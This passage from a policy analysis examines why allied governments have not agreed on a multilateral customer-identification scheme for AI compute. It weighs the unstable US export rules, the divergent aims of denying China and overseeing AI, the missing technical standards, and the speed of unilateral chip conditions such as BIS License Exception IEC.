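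That fits the record well. BIS negotiated with its partners and created the IEC exception for quantum equipment and chipmaking machines, which several countries make. It wrote the conditions itself for AI chips, most of which come from one American company. The MATCH Act fits less well, since it would press allies over machines that the United States doesn't make, but it is a bill in Congress that the administration has not adopted as policy.

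The explanation based on American power over chips covers only the American side. It doesn't explain why the EU, Japan and Britain haven't agreed on a customer check among themselves and invited others to join. They can't withhold Nvidia's chips from anyone, but they can regulate data centers on their own territory.

### Changing American rules

Governments may also have hesitated because they could not tell which American policy to match. The Commerce Department has gone through four approaches since January 2024, while the EU took more than two and a half years to negotiate the AI Act. American policy would have changed before a parliament working at that speed could pass a matching law.

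The United States made it easier for Chinese customers to buy computing hardware from January 2026, but harder for them to rent computing power from November. If a Japanese operator turned away a Chinese customer to please Washington, an American company could then sell that customer the hardware. According to the Atlantic Council, European leaders worry that a deal between Washington and Beijing could change any part of the policy. The council also says nobody is sure whether the controls are meant to protect security, raise revenue or help American industry.

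The order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models in June gave allies another example. The Trump administration has since reversed it, as the legal-affairs publication Lawfare notes.

The instability of American rules does not fully explain, however, why allies have not copied them, because every version since Trump's 2021 order has called for verifying who the customer is. A government that passed an identification law in 2022 would have found it useful under each version. The changes justify allies' reluctance to adopt American thresholds or lists of restricted countries, but they are a poor reason not to identify large customers.

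### Denying China or overseeing AI

Some governments mainly want to keep computing power from China, while others care more about dangerous models. If that disagreement is the obstacle, governments should be able to agree on general statements but not on who must report what.

The duty to check customers has developed in Washington, and the duty to report on model training has developed separately in Brussels. According to CSIS, European allies are wary of controls that openly target China because they fear for their trade with it. The older export-control regimes avoided this problem by agreeing on which items to control without naming target countries.

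Current American policy makes a joint safety rule even less likely. The National reports that Jacob Helberg, who runs Pax Silica for the State Department, said in June that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". The US government restricts chip sales but has shown little interest in requiring developers to report large training runs.

Disagreement about aims is a good explanation for the lack of a joint reporting scheme. It is a much weaker explanation for the lack of joint customer identification, since an export-control office and a safety regulator can use the same ownership record. License Exception IEC also didn't require partners to agree with US policy on China. BIS required a licence for every destination and asked partners to match the technical controls. Its presumption of refusing licences for China is part of its own licensing policy, so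 a partner could qualify without adopting it. A customer-check agreement could work the same way if every member identified all large customers and decided for itself which to refuse.

### The missing standard

Governments have no agreed customer record to adopt, and thresholds are set in two different units. If this were the main obstacle to a multilateral scheme, governments would be working on a standard first and delaying the political agreement until it was ready.

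There is little sign that technical difficulty has kept a multilateral scheme from forming. Identity checks need no new technology. Estimating a customer's training compute from its bill is harder, but regulators could agree on a rough formula and improve it. Know-your-customer rules in banking also began as broad recommendations and became more detailed over time.

Governments often create standards by cooperating, so a shared standard may be lacking because they have not tried to create one. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how to govern AI models once they are running, makes a similar argument about a treaty that limits what AI systems can do. Such a treaty would need a shared authority to evaluate models, and the study argues that governments could establish that authority by coordinating.

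### Whether conditions on chips are better

A supporter of the American approach can accept all this and still think a treaty would be worse because it would be slower. The November rule took effect in three days and had reportedly interrupted chip deliveries to four Asian countries by the following week. A Wassenaar proposal might still be undecided at its second annual meeting, by which time a data center could have been built.

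Conditions on chip sales also reach countries that would never sign a treaty. CSIS estimates that fewer than 40 countries are willing to enforce strict export controls, while nearly 150 have weak oversight. If only the first group signed, customers could avoid the rules by using data centers elsewhere, but those data centers would still have to meet their chip suppliers' conditions. The conditions can also be stricter than a treaty that every government would accept.

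This argument is convincing for export control in the next few years, but less convincing for anything that requires governments to help each other. Malaysia and Singapore have both had to ask Washington for information, and the November rule gives neither country a right to the records its own operators produce.

Some information is available only when governments combine what they have. *Beyond Training* argues that when finished models serve users across borders, regulators could see the traffic between countries only by cooperating. A training run split among three countries is a similar case. BIS could in principle demand every exporter's records and combine them, but those records identify customers at the time of a sale and are mostly meant to reveal Chinese ownership.

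Forced compliance may also not last. The Atlantic Council argues that heavy use of unilateral measures makes Europeans keener to reduce their dependence on American suppliers. If competitive chips become available elsewhere, an operator that has checked its customers only to get Nvidia chips will have less reason to continue. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the American law on which BIS relies for the November rule, itself states that multilateral controls are the most effective.

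An agreement would not create trust by itself. Russia belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, and BIS did not trust Singapore's data centers even though Singapore had signed the San Francisco Declaration. But there are options between a three-day rule and a three-year negotiation. License Exception IEC, for example, combined an American condition with a way for other countries to earn relief from it, and reached 14 countries in three months. The November rule is still open for comment, so Malaysia or any other host country can ask for a similar exception for countries that check customers themselves.
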